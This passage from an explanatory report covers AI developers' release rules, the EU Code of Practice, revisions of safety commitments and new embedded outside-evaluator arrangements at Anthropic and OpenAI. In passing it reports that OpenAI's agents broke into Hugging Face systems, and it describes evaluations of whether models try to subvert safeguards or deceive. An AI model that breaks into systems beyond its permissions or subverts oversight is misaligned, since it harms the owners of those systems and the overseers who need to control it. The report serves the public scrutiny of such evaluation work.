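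Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report if the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model publicly.

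These frameworks leave out most of the metrics in the invented release. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns separately. OpenAI addresses less severe harms outside its Preparedness Framework. Neither framework states how large a decline in the quality of replies about self-harm, or how much over-refusal, would stop a release. Developers publish scores for these behaviours in their system cards, but outsiders can't tell which scores would have stopped a release.

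### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers who sign the code agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, run state-of-the-art evaluations with serious efforts to bring out a model's full ability, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

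The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, including one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the developer has already assessed. This exception is a version of the no-worse rule and has the same weakness, because a small or saturated benchmark makes two models look more alike than they are.

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't define the word. They argue that limited access, information and time make outside evaluations less rigorous, and they propose a shared way of describing levels of access. Without one, two developers could give evaluators very different opportunities to find problems and both claim to have followed the Code.

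### Developers who set their own bar

The most serious criticism of all these rules is that the developer chooses the metric, sets the bar, runs the test and decides whether to make an exception. The developer can also change any of these after a bad result.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards the model needed. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, less than four weeks after its first warning that the model might have reached this level in cybersecurity. By then, the company had tightened isolation, encrypted saved versions of the model and expanded monitoring. The release broke no rule, and these may well be the right safeguards, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, argues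 that the framework commits OpenAI to very little because its sections on safeguards say little about how sure the company must be that they work.

Anthropic changed its commitments more openly and more often. Anthropic (2026) lists each version of its policy, and version 3.4 was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

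Some revisions are improvements, and developers need to be able to correct bad metrics. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained that the old deadline encouraged rushed work. That is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted a looser deadline would give the same explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

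A developer can help readers distinguish a change in the test from a change in the model by running the old and new versions of the test on the same models and publishing both scores. For example, one OpenAI model's emotional reliance score rose 18 points although the model had not changed, so readers could attribute the rise to the test or its grading.

A developer can go further by publishing its release rule before testing, including the metrics, grader, sample sizes, ceilings and margins, and what it will do if offline and online results disagree. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which let outsiders see which corrections came after the outcomes. The main objection is that the developer could train the model to pass a published rule. To avoid this, it could leave the details with an outside evaluator and publish them after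 the decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers how results inform decisions, and developers could adopt something similar for everyday harms.

### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

A published rule helps only if someone can check whether the developer followed it. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked from a distance and under contracts that restricted what they could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Evaluators sometimes have more influence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, followed by an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

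OpenAI and Anthropic promised more in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 in negotiations over publication, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

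Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16). The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Task and access | Limits on publication |
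|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
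| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, examining whether models try to subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower tasks. METR examines alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, helps monitor and debug training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes its six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's task is the closest to checking a developer's metrics, though it doesn't cover subjects such as self-harm.

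Critics argue that this is much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

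Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that time matters as much as access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

Funding is another difficulty. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient. Under both programmes, the developer still makes the release decision.

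Evaluators inside a company can see things that a system card leaves out, such as a test that the developer dropped or a ceiling that it moved. Whether they can tell the public depends on their agreement with the company. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator that a team replaced its self-harm test after a bad result. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluator could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, the evaluator could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers might not learn what happened to the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.
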